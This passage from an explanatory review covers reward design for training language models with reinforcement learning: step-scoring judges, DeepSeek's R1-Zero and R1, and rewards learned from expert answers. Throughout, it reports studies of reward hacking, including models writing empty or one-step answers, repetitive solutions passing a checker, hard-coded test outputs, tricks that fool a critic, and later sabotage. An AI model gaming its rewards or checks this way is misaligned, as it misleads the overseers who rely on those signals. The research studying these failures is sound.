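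That result is a reason for caution about the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that process reward models are a direct application of potential-based shaping. A judge's score can serve as a potential, but the guarantee then holds only if the designer rewards changes in the score. Gao and colleagues' first reward used the score itself at every step.

### Better judges, and better ways to fool them

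Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) present the strongest recent evidence against step rewards in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a small language model on AIME problems with a judge's score as its only reward. The score rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4%. AIME is hard for a model of that size under any reward, so the low accuracy matters less than the rise in score without a matching gain in accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the rise in score to changes in style.

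The two judges tested led to different faults. With one, the model wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, and with the other it wrote very little and so avoided mistakes. The second judge's reward was the minimum step score, which may help explain the short answers.

Tiwari and colleagues also altered existing solutions to test what the judges could detect. Both judges correctly ignored changes in wording. But when they paired a solution with an unrelated question, the second judge's score usually stayed the same. The first judge detected the mismatch but was less reliable at detecting false assumptions in the reasoning.

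Much of the recent work in favour of step scores reduces the resources that judges need or makes them more accurate. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without step labels. The judge writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is correct, but is rewarded only for the prediction. Checking the steps carefully helps it predict the outcome, so a sparse reward can train it to give dense feedback. A judge with 4 billion parameters did well after training on only about 3,200 solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also learns to score steps from final answers alone, on the assumption that a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest step.

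Fan and colleagues tested their judge on ProcessBench, which measures how well a judge finds the first mistake in a solution. A good score there does not make a judge safe to train on. Cheng and colleagues' judge had the best average score on ProcessBench at the time, but the model they trained with it still learned to get high scores for empty answers.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the model began exploiting the new judge much later than it did a judge trained on human labels, but it eventually ended up writing a single step and stopping. When the researchers trained another judge on the new judge's labels, these trivial answers disappeared, but the model put its whole solution into one long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

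*ConsensusBench* divides the final goal into intermediate results that a program can check in the same way as the final answer, so it doesn't need a judge to assess quality. This is closer to rewarding a robot for completed subgoals, and it depends on the problem having intermediate results that most good solutions share.

### Exploiting the final answer

A sparse reward can reward the wrong behavior if its success condition doesn't fully capture the task. For example, if a model is rewarded for writing code that passes three tests, a program that hard-codes the three expected outputs earns the same reward as a real solution.

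Cheng and colleagues documented a mathematics run in which the program that checked final answers began to accept some very long, repetitive solutions as correct. The first appeared at training step 361, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Counting such solutions as wrong helped little, because the model began repeating itself in ways the researchers' measure missed. The run also used step scores, at twice their normal weight, so the final-answer reward may not have been the only cause. The judge didn't catch the repetition either, because its training data contained nothing like it.

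Learning to exploit rewards may affect a model's behaviour beyond the training task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes research in which models that learned to exploit rewards during training later engaged in more serious misbehaviour, including sabotage.

A success condition can also be correct but incomplete. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, because nothing in its reward discouraged this.

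### Worked examples before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek used demonstrations to help fix the readability problem. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a clear, conversational style and trained the model to imitate them before reinforcement learning began. It also added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

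*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that DeepSeek next used the model's own solutions as demonstrations. DeepSeek had the model write many solutions, kept the best, and mixed them with other kinds of examples to make a set of about 800,000 for further imitation. It then ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the two models on a range of tests, including these:

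| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1's mathematics results were either barely better than R1-Zero's or worse, but R1 was far better at following instructions and answering general questions. The initial examples therefore seem mainly to have supplied a goal, by showing what a readable solution looks like. They were not necessary as guidance in mathematics, since R1-Zero had learned to solve problems without them. But R1 also had the later stages and extra rewards, so the table doesn't show how much the initial examples contributed.

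DeepSeek deliberately trained R1-Zero without demonstrations because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. Whether demonstrations can be left out depends on the starting model. HIL-SERL's robot, which had no comparable experience to build on, never succeeded without human help.

### Learning a reward from expert answers

For tasks such as writing poetry, no program can check the answer, but there are plenty of good examples. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use inverse reinforcement learning to turn such examples into a reward. They start from a model close to the maximum-entropy one:

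P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × exp(reward / β)

P₀ is the probability that the language model gave the answer before training, and β now sets how close the trained model stays to the original. The method makes the experts' answers more probable by raising the reward for them and lowering it for the model's own answers.

In practice, the reward comes from a *critic*, here a model that judges answers rather than the value estimator in DDPG. The critic compares an expert's answer with the model's answer to the same question, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The model gets a reward of 1 if the critic labels its answer as the expert's, and the critic gets 1 if it labels the expert's answer correctly. Both get a smaller reward for a tie.

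In one version, the critic receives a reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie, so its best strategy is to do so whenever it is less than 55% sure of its choice. Without this option, the critic would have to guess between equally good answers, and the model would learn from noise. The method resembles generative adversarial imitation learning, except that the critic compares answers in pairs and reasons in words before deciding. The same language model acts as both the critic and the policy that generates answers.

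Cai and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, where the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, on general mathematics problems, and on poetry:

| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics, 1.5 billion | Mathematics, 7 billion | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward learned from expert answers | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
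| Reward from checked answers | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | not possible |

The demonstrations contained only the experts' answers, so they gave the model a goal but very little guidance, and it had to find the reasoning by trial and error. On Countdown, it learned to try combinations, check them and go back when they failed. Its accuracy rose from 33% with a limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning to 61% with a limit of 4,096, while the imitating model stayed at about 41% regardless of the limit. Cai and colleagues also tried to add guidance by having the untrained model write an explanation for each expert answer and then imitate the result. This method reached only 12.5% on Countdown, probably because the explanations were poor.

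Training with the learned reward came closest to training with checked answers on Countdown, where the critic can verify a solution with simple arithmetic. For models of the same size, the gap was 3.3 percentage points on Countdown and 9.6 in general mathematics, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it.

The poetry result is harder to interpret because another language model, GPT-5, compared the poems. It chose the new poems more often, but human readers might not. Training was also less stable on poetry, with the rewards for the model and the critic swinging up and down.

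The model also exploited this reward, by cycling through a set of tricks that the critic wrongly rewarded. As the critic learned to detect one trick, it became worse at detecting others. Cai and colleagues therefore took half of the critic's training examples from the model's earlier answers, so that it could still detect old tricks. Without this, accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with plain imitation. The remedy resembles the fresh human judgements in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, but it doesn't need a person to make them.

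However, it is hard to inspect what the critic rewards. It can give detailed reasons for a choice, but Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a short, stable set of criteria from these reasons, and its preferences may change considerably during training. A designer can check by hand whether a written formula favours the intended behaviour, but can test this critic only on examples.
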